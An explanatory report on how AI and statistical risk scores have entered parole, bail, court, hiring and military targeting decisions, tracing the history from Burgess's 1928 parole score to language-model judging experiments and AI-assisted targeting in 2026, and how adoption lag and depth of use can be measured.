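# How quickly AI enters court, welfare, hiring, credit and military decisions, and what the delay means for AI risk

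## What is the gap between what AI can do and what institutions use it for?

An adoption gap is the difference between what a technology can do and what people use it for. Courts, banks, welfare offices, employers and armies all have such a gap with AI, and it can go in either direction. An institution may keep deciding cases the old way for decades after a researcher has built a system that could help, or it may use a system widely before anyone has shown that it improves decisions.

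Parole lies near one extreme of this gap and air warfare near the other. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points score for predicting which prisoners would violate parole. Illinois began to use it in 1932–33, but in 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions, according to Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003). The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* reports that such tools spread through American criminal justice mainly in the 1970s and 1980s. By contrast, when the United States and Israel opened a war on Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software, to help do this, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by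 AI* (2026).

One figure is the number of states that had a score, regardless of whether or how their parole boards used it, and the other is the number of targets in a single military campaign. Comparing them requires common terms and a way to measure use.

### Which decisions are consequential

A decision is consequential when it changes someone's liberty, income, work, credit or chance of staying alive. Judges, parole boards, welfare agencies, employers, lenders and armed forces make such decisions.

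US rules differ on which uses of AI count as consequential. Under the definition in the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), federal agencies treat an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to credit or employment, government services, and health and safety. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose duties on companies begin in January 2027, applies the phrase "consequential decision" to employment, lending, public benefits, education, housing, insurance and health care. Its list omits courts and armed forces, so a count of consequential AI systems based on it would leave out sentencing scores and targeting tools.

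The five fields are similar enough to compare. In each, people must repeatedly judge from incomplete records who someone is or what they will do. They often see only some of the outcomes. For example, a lender learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. The fields also differ in ways that could speed or slow the adoption of AI. A lender loses its own money when a loan goes bad, while a welfare agency spends public money and answers to a legislature. A defendant can contest evidence before a judge, but someone facing an air strike has no hearing.

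### Predictive and generative, advisory and binding

A predictive system is a statistical or machine-learning model that scores a person or case for a future outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed loan payment. The resulting number or category is called a risk score. Burgess's tally was a predictive system, and so are the credit-scoring models that banks use today. A generative system, such as a large language model, produces text, analysis or recommendations on request.

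An institution usually has to build or buy a predictive system for one particular job, which leaves a record such as a contract, a budget line or a statute. But anyone with a web browser can ask a generative system about a file they are working on, whether or not their employer has made any decision about using it.

An advisory system makes recommendations that a human is formally free to ignore. A human decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. A binding system decides the case without human approval, as when a lender's software refuses an application that no employee has seen.

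Most systems in the five fields are officially advisory, but that label can be misleading. OPM tells agencies that whether an AI output is the principal basis for a decision is a "functional, not formal" question, so the output can qualify even when a human signs the decision. Under the OPM memorandum, a use is generally not high-impact if an official reads the applicant's documents and reaches an independent conclusion, but the same software is high-impact if officials merely ratify its output. Similarly, the Colorado act's "meaningful human review" requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Classifying a tool under either test requires observing officials at work, because a purchase contract doesn't show how they use it.

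### Five stages from method to outcome

An AI method has to pass through several stages before it affects anyone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity. It separates the invention of a method from the development of products, and both from adoption and diffusion. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) separates an organisation's choice to buy a tool from an individual's choice to consult it, and both from how often people let its output replace their own judgment. Together the two accounts give five stages at which progress can stall: invention, product, adoption, reliance and effect on outcomes.

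A decision becomes technically feasible for AI when a system has matched or beaten the people who normally make it, on real or realistic cases and by a stated measure. Exam results rarely meet that standard. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the Knight essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that this reveals little about practising law, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter over skills that are harder to test. So a gap between doing well on a test and doing well on the job can open as early as invention, the stage when a method is developed.

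The Knight essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including predicting criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used regression, a decades-old technique that fits a weighted sum of a few recorded facts to past outcomes. Newer machine-learning methods were rare, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, were absent. The essay attributes this mainly to safety concerns, since developers find it hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every setting. However, an agency that uses an old method is not necessarily missing out, because newer methods may predict no better from the same records.

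Adoption is an institution's choice to install or permit a system for a kind of decision, and diffusion is the spread of adoption across institutions over time. A product can be on the market without any institution adopting it. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management warned federal agencies that failing to adopt AI might be compromising the efficiency and quality of their hiring, and told them not to wait for the AI features it was adding to the government's recruitment software.

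Reliance is how often decision-makers change or settle a decision because of an AI system's output. It can stay near zero even after an institution has paid for a system. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work in, or closely study, medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare. One public-sector participant described AI recommendations as one more piece of information for decision-makers, who are "usually more swayed by personal stories". But a participant from medicine saw clinicians become more open to AI as the tools improved and as a hospital offered its staff a secure language model. Sixteen interviews can show why people resist AI or come to accept it, but not how many do.

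The last stage is the effect on outcomes, such as whether fewer people reoffend, default, wrongly lose benefits or die. Institutions can rely heavily on AI without improving any of these. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose as AI was introduced into targeting, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This does not establish that AI caused the rise, but it gives no support to the hope that better software means fewer civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

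### Measuring lag and depth

The adoption lag is the number of years between technical feasibility and a stated level of use:

adoption lag = year of the stated level of use − year of technical feasibility

The level of adoption has to be stated because the lag depends heavily on it. If parole scores are dated from 1928, the lag was four or five years to first use in Illinois, but more than 33 years to use by half of the American states, since only two states had a statistical method in 1961. The starting year is also open to argument, because a test on old records, a trial with working officials and a product launch may be years apart.

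The lag is negative if an institution uses a system widely before anyone has shown that it matches human deciders, and undefined if nobody ever makes the comparison. A leap is a move from little use to large-scale use within about two years, and it can follow a long lag or almost none.

Lag says when use arrived and leaves open how much of it there is. Depth of use fills that in. It is the share of all decisions that a system shapes, as opposed to the share of institutions that own one:

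depth of use = share of institutions with the system × share of their cases on which they use it × rate of reliance

Suppose a country has 100 welfare offices, each deciding 1,000 claims a year, and 60 of them have an AI tool for assessing claims. Staff in those offices use it on 20% of their cases, or 12,000 claims, and its output changes or settles the decision in half of those. The tool has then affected 6,000 of 100,000 decisions, or 6%, although a newspaper could truthfully report that 60% of offices have adopted AI. If the other 40 offices bought the tool and used it in the same way, the share of decisions affected would rise only to 10%. If the original 60 instead used it on 80% of their cases and followed it as often as before, the share would reach 24%.

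Counting how often officials agree with an AI system overstates how much they rely on it, because some would have reached the same answer unaided. Similarly, if an office records only overrides, a low rate could mean that officials defer to the system or that they would have made the same decisions without it.

The example also assumes that all offices are the same size. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Large organisations adopt AI more often, so counting institutions equally can understate how many people work in or deal with one that uses AI.

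Counting users can overstate how much AI is used. The Knight essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

### Why the figures are weak

No field routinely publishes all three factors of depth. Most of the available data comes from surveys in which institutions describe their own use of AI, and the wording of a question can affect the results more than a year of real change in use does.

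Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the question is worded. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. In November the Bureau began to ask about "any of its business functions", and measured use went from about 10% to 17% (Bick et al., *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, St. Louis Fed, 2026). Measured adoption therefore passed 15% in the month the question changed. Several researchers had taken the earlier, lower figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly.

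The same economists concluded that the way AI use was measured explained most of the gap between the 35% to 40% of American workers who reported using AI on the job and the 5% to 7% of firms that reported using it. In Europe, where statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask about any purpose, the share of firms using AI for anything is about five times the share using it in production. If the European pattern held in the United States, 34% of firms would be using AI, twice the share measured with the reworded American question. The projection is rough, since a later starting month would raise it to 45%. Still, it suggests that a longer list of examples might raise the official American figure again even if no firm changed what it does.

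Self-reports have some value when the question stays fixed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. But the surveys cover business in general, so they count a firm whether it uses AI to rank job applicants or to write advertisements. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring of 2026.

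Definitions of AI also complicate any long comparison. The Census Bureau gave machine learning and virtual agents among its examples, so a lender that scored every applicant with an old regression could truthfully have answered that it did not use AI. Colorado's act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, as well as tools used solely to summarise information for a human reviewer. The exclusion of summaries matters more for generative systems. A caseworker who reads only a model's summary of a claim sees only the facts the summary includes, yet the official count would not include this use.

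Some users prefer to keep their use of AI private. A participant from the legal field told Yu and colleagues that after reports of misuse it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for legal work. People who feel that way will under-report their use, and it is unknown by how much because they are the only ones who could say. Colorado's requirement that companies tell people about certain AI systems and keep records for three years should make use easier to measure there from 2027, but only for the tools it covers.

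Vendors' own figures tend to be too high. Customer totals count contracts, which measure only the first of depth's three factors. Accuracy figures can also mislead. The American health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that appeared highly accurate in internal validation. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. According to the Knight essay, one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, so in testing the model could use information that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction.

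Military use is the hardest to measure because the institution controls nearly all the evidence. The figure of 1,000 targets in a day came from the press, and Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, credits AI with only part of it. The total does not show how many targets the software proposed, how many proposals officers rejected or how long they spent on each. On the first day of the war, a strike also hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. American officials quoted in the press confirmed US involvement. According to O'Connor, accounts of the strike attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Nearly nine months later, in late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own inquiry.

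## When did machines become good enough to inform these decisions?

Machines became good enough for different parts of the work at different times. In 1928 a points score could sort parole candidates by risk. By 2018 a machine-learning model could outperform New York's bail judges in a simulation, and by 2026 a language model had applied a legal doctrine more reliably than federal judges in the same experiment. Each year is a separate starting point for measuring the adoption lag, and each is open to dispute.

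### Burgess's parole score

In 1923 the sociologist Hornell Hart proposed scoring candidates for parole on facts linked to success, then working out how often men with each score violated parole. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Ernest Burgess carried out the idea five years later. Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, drawn equally from three Illinois prisons, and sorted the men by 21 factors, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for every factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees overall. Burgess then grouped the men by total score and worked out what share of each group had violated parole.

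| Points | Men | Minor violations | Major violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

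The groups add up to 1,000 men, although the study covered 3,000. Of those 1,000 men, 285 violated parole.

For example, a hypothetical prisoner might have committed fraud with one accomplice. If 20% of paroled fraudsters violated parole, compared with 28.5% of all parolees, he earns a point for his type of offence. If 35% of men with one accomplice violated, he earns no point for that factor. If he earns points on 11 of the other 19 factors, his total is 12. Of the men with 12 points, 15.1% violated, so his estimated risk is 15.1%. One more point would have lowered it to 8.8%, and one fewer would have raised it to 22.7%.

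The method gave one point to any category with a below-average violation rate, so a category with a 5% rate counted the same as one with a 28% rate. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, Harvard researchers who built a similar table for a Massachusetts reformatory, soon objected to this. The flaw made little difference, though. When George Vold scored Minnesota parolees with and without weights, the two sets of scores ranked the men in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later found that a table with 12 factors predicted as well as one with all 21.

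Burgess's score was much better at finding safe candidates than at finding future violators. Of the 208 men with 14 points or more, only four violated. But predicting that none of the 1,000 men would violate would have produced 285 errors, and using the table to predict violations only for the 110 men in the two groups where a majority violated would have produced 243, a 15% reduction. In 1949, Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan calculated a similar average reduction, 16%, for 22 published tables.

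Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the Illinois men would do. They were slightly more accurate than the score at predicting success, much less accurate at predicting failure, and undecided about a sizeable fraction of the men. This makes 1928 a defensible date for technical feasibility, but a generous one, because the psychiatrists were not the parole board and Burgess never tested his score against the people who made the decisions. He also built the table from the same men it described, all of whom had already won parole.

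### Experts against formulas

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl generalised this kind of contest by asking whether an expert who weighs information about a person informally forecasts better than an equation or table that combines the same information the same way every time. Psychologists call the expert's approach clinical prediction and the formula's approach statistical or mechanical prediction. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, he answered a series of objections that the contest was artificial and concluded that the existing studies strongly favoured statistical prediction.

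Later reviews drew on far more evidence. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the informal one. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinician was more accurate in at most 5% of the studies. In the remaining studies, about half or more of the total, neither method had a large advantage.

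A system only has to match human deciders to be technically feasible, so ties count in favour of the formulas. They met that standard in about 95% of the comparisons. But their advantage is in combining facts that someone has already recorded, and people remain good at collecting those facts. The review also covered studies on health and behaviour, so it is not evidence that a particular lender's or employer's formula works.

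### Bail and the missing outcomes

American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. The decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a natural test for machine learning. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 of these decisions from New York City. They trained a model on past cases to predict misconduct after release, mainly failing to return to court, and compared its ranking of defendants with the judges' choices.

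The comparison is hard because court records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the evaluation data as coming from "the very decision system we seek to improve".

The missing outcomes for jailed defendants can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a bad record because a reliable employer vouches for him in court, and jails another with the same record who has no such support. The case files don't record this difference. A model that learns only from the released man will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed one.

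New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to compare their model with the judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The records show how all 90 people the lenient judge released behaved. The researchers can use the model to pick the ten riskiest of those 90 and treat them as jailed, which leaves 80. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model's choices were better at the same jailing rate. This comparison requires no guesses about how the people the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, but it can only test the effect of jailing more people than that judge did.

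Kleinberg and colleagues' largest estimates come from a simulation that reranked all defendants, which required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Their algorithm could cut crime, including missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. However, another machine-learning model discriminated against Black defendants in New York bail data even though its inputs excluded race and ethnicity.

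Statisticians have not fully solved the selective-labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when judges may have seen things that the data lack. Narrowing the range to a single figure requires two assumptions. Among defendants with the same record, release must be unrelated to how they would behave if released, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. The first assumption fails if judges respond to something that predicts behavior but is missing from the data, such as an employer's presence in the courtroom.

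A second analysis of the same New York decisions supports a more modest conclusion. The MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A model might therefore help, but not necessarily with every judge.

One good model doesn't show that the others are good enough. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, has informed American court decisions on more than a million defendants. Yet it predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*, a paper on building algorithms from psychological principles. Machines therefore became good enough to inform bail decisions in 2018, but only in the case of one model in a simulation, and courts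 had used weaker tools long before that.

### Language models as judges

Judges also read competing arguments and apply the law to the facts. Risk scores do neither, but language models can attempt both, and researchers have begun to give them the same tasks as judges and candidates for judicial office.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test in which three language models failed the written part of the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. They did well on 50 multiple-choice questions about the law. But in the written part, which gives human candidates two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment, they cited provisions incorrectly, invented material and argued weakly. The researchers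 also had language models mark the exam, and the models' marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, who had decided a fictional version of a real war-crimes appeal. The experiment varied whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful peacemaker or a man who mocked the tribunal. The defendant's character should have made no difference in law, but it influenced the judges. GPT-4o mostly ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. When precedent supported the conviction of the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. The comparison was not quite equal, because the trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o and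 the model worked from its own summary.

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran next chose an ordinary car accident. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had already decided in an experiment. An injured passenger had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages, such as pain and disfigurement. The court had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which would cap the award at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would not. In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, where the law of the place of the accident governs. In the others, it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived.

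GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The judges were correct 52% of the time, and older models such as GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout about 50%. The judges' low score seems partly to reflect a dislike of the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%, and they departed from the law more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule. Some judges may have been using discretion that the standard allows.

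The 61 judges are different people with different experiences, while the 200 GPT-5 runs all come from one model with different random seeds. The perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5 is consistent on this problem, not that it would succeed on 200 different problems.

Consistency may disappear in harder cases. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly asked earlier models to pick the winner of the same legal dispute, and some gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had stronger and weaker models write the arguments for each side of 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, then measured how far the quality of the advocate swayed a model acting as judge. They could not score the rulings as right or wrong because they had chosen cases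 on which competent judges had disagreed.

Newer models have since surpassed every model in these experiments, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the failures on the Polish exam and the unstable answers are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4.1 failed the Polish exam and did no better than chance on the car accident case, while GPT-5, one generation later, made no errors on the accident case.

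### Is accuracy enough?

All of these tests depend on a measure, and critics object that a system can score well on a convenient measure and still be unfit to inform a real decision. Burgess, for example, counted minor and major violations together. The men with 10 points had a 34.1% violation rate, but more than half of their violations were minor, so a parole board that cared only about serious failures would have found them much less risky. Bail adds another difficulty because a judge often sets a sum of money, which the defendant may or may not be able to pay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that forecasting who will miss court differs from estimating what a given bail decision will cause.

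A score can also go out of date. Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and applied it to 2,838 released in the following six months. In the second group, outcomes no longer worsened steadily from low risk to high. Illinois drew up a table in 1938, and Michael Hakeem found that men paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated less often than it predicted at every score, with an average difference of about 13%.

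People may also disagree about what the decision is for. Legal formalists think judges should apply the rules as written, while legal realists think judges do, and sometimes should, depart from them for the sake of justice or good policy. A formalist would call GPT-5 the better judge in the car-accident case, but a realist could see its perfect score as a defect. Posner and Saran leave the question open. Instructions may not be enough to change a model's approach. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's good qualities but gave them no weight.

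Defenders of the machines can reply that human decision-makers face the same difficulties. Judges never learn what the people they jailed would have done, and parole boards also rely on memories of earlier prisoners. Knowing prisoners personally doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the 1930s Ferris Laune asked Illinois inmates to rate the parole prospects of men they knew. By 1950 researchers could check 110 of those forecasts, and the inmates had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, according to Schuessler. Neither did much better than assuming everyone had the average risk.

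The reply is convincing where people agree on the outcome to predict. If forecasts are imperfect, the errors of formulas and people should be compared, and formulas usually do at least as well. The reply also holds against the objection that scores become outdated, since Ohlin showed that the first-year results of recent parolees could restore a table to reasonable accuracy each year. It does much less to settle disputes over what a decision should achieve. A judge has legal authority to weigh fairness against a rule, and a system does not gain that authority by predicting or following rules more accurately.

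The choice of starting year can therefore change the measured lag by decades. For parole, the year is 1928 if a score only has to do about as well as prison psychiatrists. If there must also be a way to keep the score current, the year is 1954, when Ohlin completed that work, and every parole lag is 26 years shorter. For bail the year is 2018, and for a straightforward question of which state's law applies it is 2026. Hard appeals have no starting year, because there is no agreed answer for a model to match. Meehl's review makes 1954 a plausible early date for formulas in general, but lending, welfare, hiring and targeting each need a separate test.

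## How long did courts and parole boards take to use risk scores?

Illinois began using Burgess's parole score within five years of its publication. Most of the other states that adopted parole scores did so in the 1980s or later, by which time many legislatures were abolishing parole. New York had a point scale for releasing defendants before trial in 1961, long before anyone had shown that a score could outperform a judge. Many jurisdictions adopted bail scores in the 2010s, but the scores met organised opposition within a few years.

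### Why Illinois moved first

*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the Illinois score to a scandal. In 1926 escaping prisoners murdered a deputy warden, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission to examine the parole system, and Burgess devised his score for its report.

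Parole decisions at the time were hasty. According to Harcourt, a supervisor and three assistants decided on parole in a system with more than 7,000 prisoners. They spent two or three minutes with each man they saw. The files were so jumbled that putting one in order could take a researcher a day or more. In 1927 the legislature enlarged the board to a supervisor and nine members and gave it its own funds.

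John Landesco, who had done field work for the commission's research, then joined the board. At his urging, the legislature passed a law in 1933 to hire sociologists and actuaries who would make a prediction for every parole candidate. Burgess's former students took many of these jobs. By 1939 the board had three of these specialists, who prepared a report on each man's chances on parole.

The specialists were supposed to keep improving the tables, but two of the state's three main prisons kept the same prediction method from 1934 until at least 1940, and the third kept it into the 1950s.

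### Why other parole boards held back

It is uncertain whether Illinois was ever the only state using parole prediction. Gault (1933), in *Underpinning Parole in Illinois*, reported that New Jersey had already adopted it and that Minnesota was applying it informally with an error of only 2%. Harcourt counts just one state besides Illinois using it as late as 1961. New Jersey may have let its system lapse, or may have announced more than it carried out. The Minnesota figure is also doubtful as a measure of individual forecasts, since Burgess's table misjudged about a quarter of the men. It may come from comparing predicted and actual violation rates for whole groups, which is a much easier test.

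Norman Hayner, a sociologist at the University of Washington, served on Washington State's parole board from 1951 to 1956, according to the author note in his *Setting the Minimum Sentence in Washington State*. In 1958 he published "Why do parole boards lag in the use of prediction scores?" Hayner wrote that board members were sensitive to public opinion and firmly believed that each case was unique. He wrote that they also wanted to encourage prisoners to use their time well, worked under legal and customary limits on whom they could release, and had objections to the prediction devices themselves.

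Nearly all of the 21 factors in Burgess's score were fixed by the time a man was sentenced, and only his punishment record reflected his conduct in prison. A board that relied on the score alone would have given prisoners little reason to learn a trade or attend school. Ferris Laune, the first actuary at Joliet prison, tried to solve this by measuring attitudes that could change during a sentence, but a follow-up found that his approach predicted no better than Burgess's (Wenk 1979, *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index*).

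Boards also faced more public criticism for releasing a dangerous man than for keeping a harmless one in prison. If a man killed someone after his release, newspapers could report the mistake, but nobody would ever find out that a man kept in prison was harmless. Burgess's score was best at identifying safe candidates, so it mainly reduced the kind of error for which boards took little blame.

Harcourt gives more weight to money, arguing that boards relied on personal judgment because they lacked the resources for anything else, not because they opposed statistics. California, for example, appointed its first parole officer in 1914, about two decades after it introduced parole, and had no real field staff until the 1930s. Such shortages explain the slow start better than they explain why Hayner's colleagues were still holding back in the 1950s. Boards could add up points for almost nothing,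 though collecting reliable facts about each prisoner was more expensive.

States also had a technical reason for caution, because they couldn't simply copy the Illinois table. Tables built on different groups of parolees gave inconsistent results, and in 1949 Ohlin and Duncan found that tables predicted less well on new cases in every study they reviewed. Each state therefore needed its own records and someone to keep its table up to date.

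Half a century after Burgess's report, Wenk still described personal estimates as more common in the field than prediction tables. With a federal grant, his team used data on 4,146 young people released by the California Youth Authority to design a tool that presented statistical predictions in a form caseworkers would accept. The researchers expected to lose some accuracy by doing this.

### The burst that began in the 1970s

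By 1970 every state and the federal government had indeterminate sentencing, under which a judge set a broad range and a parole board decided when to release the prisoner. Critics called these decisions arbitrary and inconsistent. Boards responded with written guidelines, many of which included a risk score, according to *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*.

The federal parole authorities adopted the best-known version in the early 1970s. They combined the seriousness of a prisoner's offence with a "Salient Factor Score" to find a normal range of months to serve, and officials had to give reasons for going outside it. The score used seven facts:

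- prior convictions
- prior imprisonment
- age when first imprisoned
- whether the offence involved car theft or cheques
- earlier parole revocations
- drug history
- employment history

The designers of the federal score chose Burgess's method of adding points because it was simple and easy for staff to calculate. The method was already more than 40 years old, so the score was adopted because boards' needs had changed.

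According to Harcourt's later count, summarised in Gross's *History, Race, and Prediction* (2008), California adopted a risk score in the 1970s, and 26 more states had followed by 2004.

| Stage of adoption | Year | Years since 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois begins to use a score | 1932–33 | 4–5 |
| Two states use one | 1961 | 33 |
| California and the federal government adopt scores | 1970s | 42–51 |
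| At least 27 states have adopted one | 2004 | 76 |

It therefore took between 33 and 76 years for half of the states to adopt a risk score. The lag was probably more than 50 years, because Gross writes that adoption sped up in the 1980s and 1990s.

Some states and the federal government were ending parole as risk scores spread. Maine abolished parole in 1975, Illinois ended parole release in the late 1970s, and Congress voted in 1984 to phase out federal parole. Gross counted 12 states that no longer offered parole in new cases. The 27 adopters make up 54% of all states, but about 71% of the 38 that still had parole, if all 27 were among them. Some of the increase in adoption came too late to affect many prisoners.

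The most popular tool was the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, which eight states used for parole. It weighs many more facts than the federal score did. Harcourt suggests that it was popular partly because agencies also use it for other purposes, such as deciding how closely to supervise people. An agency can extend a tool it already owns to another decision at little cost, which helps explain why adoption accelerated once it had begun.

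### Bail: early use and a second burst

In 1961 the Vera Foundation, a charity in New York, launched the Manhattan Bail Project. Law students interviewed people who had just been arrested and gave them points for ties to the city, such as a steady job, a long-standing address or relatives nearby. They recommended release without bail for those with enough points. The project withheld some recommendations from judges to create a comparison group. Judges released about 60% of the defendants whose recommendations they saw, but only about 15% of similar defendants in the comparison group. Very few of those released missed court.

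The experiment showed that information about defendants could change judges' decisions, but not that the points were the right ones, because the staff had chosen them by judgment instead of fitting them to past outcomes. Other cities copied the project within a few years, and in 1966 Congress passed a Bail Reform Act that favoured release without payment in federal cases. If the 2018 New York simulation was the first time a model outperformed bail judges, courts adopted bail scores more than half a century before that.

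The second burst of adoption came in the 2010s. *The Promises and Perils of Evidence-Based Corrections* (Klingele, 2015) links the broader move towards statistical tools to low crime rates and the financial crisis, which gave reformers an opening to reduce the number of people under state control. Many cities and states were also coming to see cash bail as unjust because it jailed people for being poor. The criminal-justice news outlet The Appeal reported that many of them turned to risk scores as another way to decide whom to hold.

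The Laura and John Arnold Foundation built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, from about 750,000 cases, and Kentucky began using it across the state in 2013. It rates defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and flags some as a risk for violence. It uses only age, the current charge and criminal history, so nobody has to interview the defendant. EPIC, a privacy group, warns that other pretrial tools may use employment, family background and neighbourhood crime.

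Like Burgess's table, the score for the risk of missing court can be worked out by hand. A defendant gets one point for having another case pending, one for any past conviction, two for one missed hearing in the past two years or four for more than one, and one for an older missed hearing. A man who has another case pending and a past conviction, and who missed one hearing last year, gets four of seven possible points, which converts to a score of 4 out of 6.

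In June 2015 the foundation said that 29 jurisdictions, including three entire states, had adopted the tool or agreed to do so. Parole scores had spread much more slowly, taking nearly 30 years to reach a second state by Harcourt's count. A single funder had paid for the research and was offering everybody the same ready-made tool, so no court had to build its own.

New Jersey made the biggest change. From January 2017 it almost eliminated cash bail, introduced the Public Safety Assessment statewide and allowed judges to detain high-risk defendants after a hearing. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. That fall doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the state changed several rules at once and part of the fall came before the law took effect.

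California tried to follow with a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, but the bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25. Some civil-rights groups that wanted to end cash bail also opposed it because they feared the scores would be biased against Black and Latino defendants. Cash bail remained, and counties could keep using the risk-assessment tools they already had.

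### Sentencing and the Loomis case

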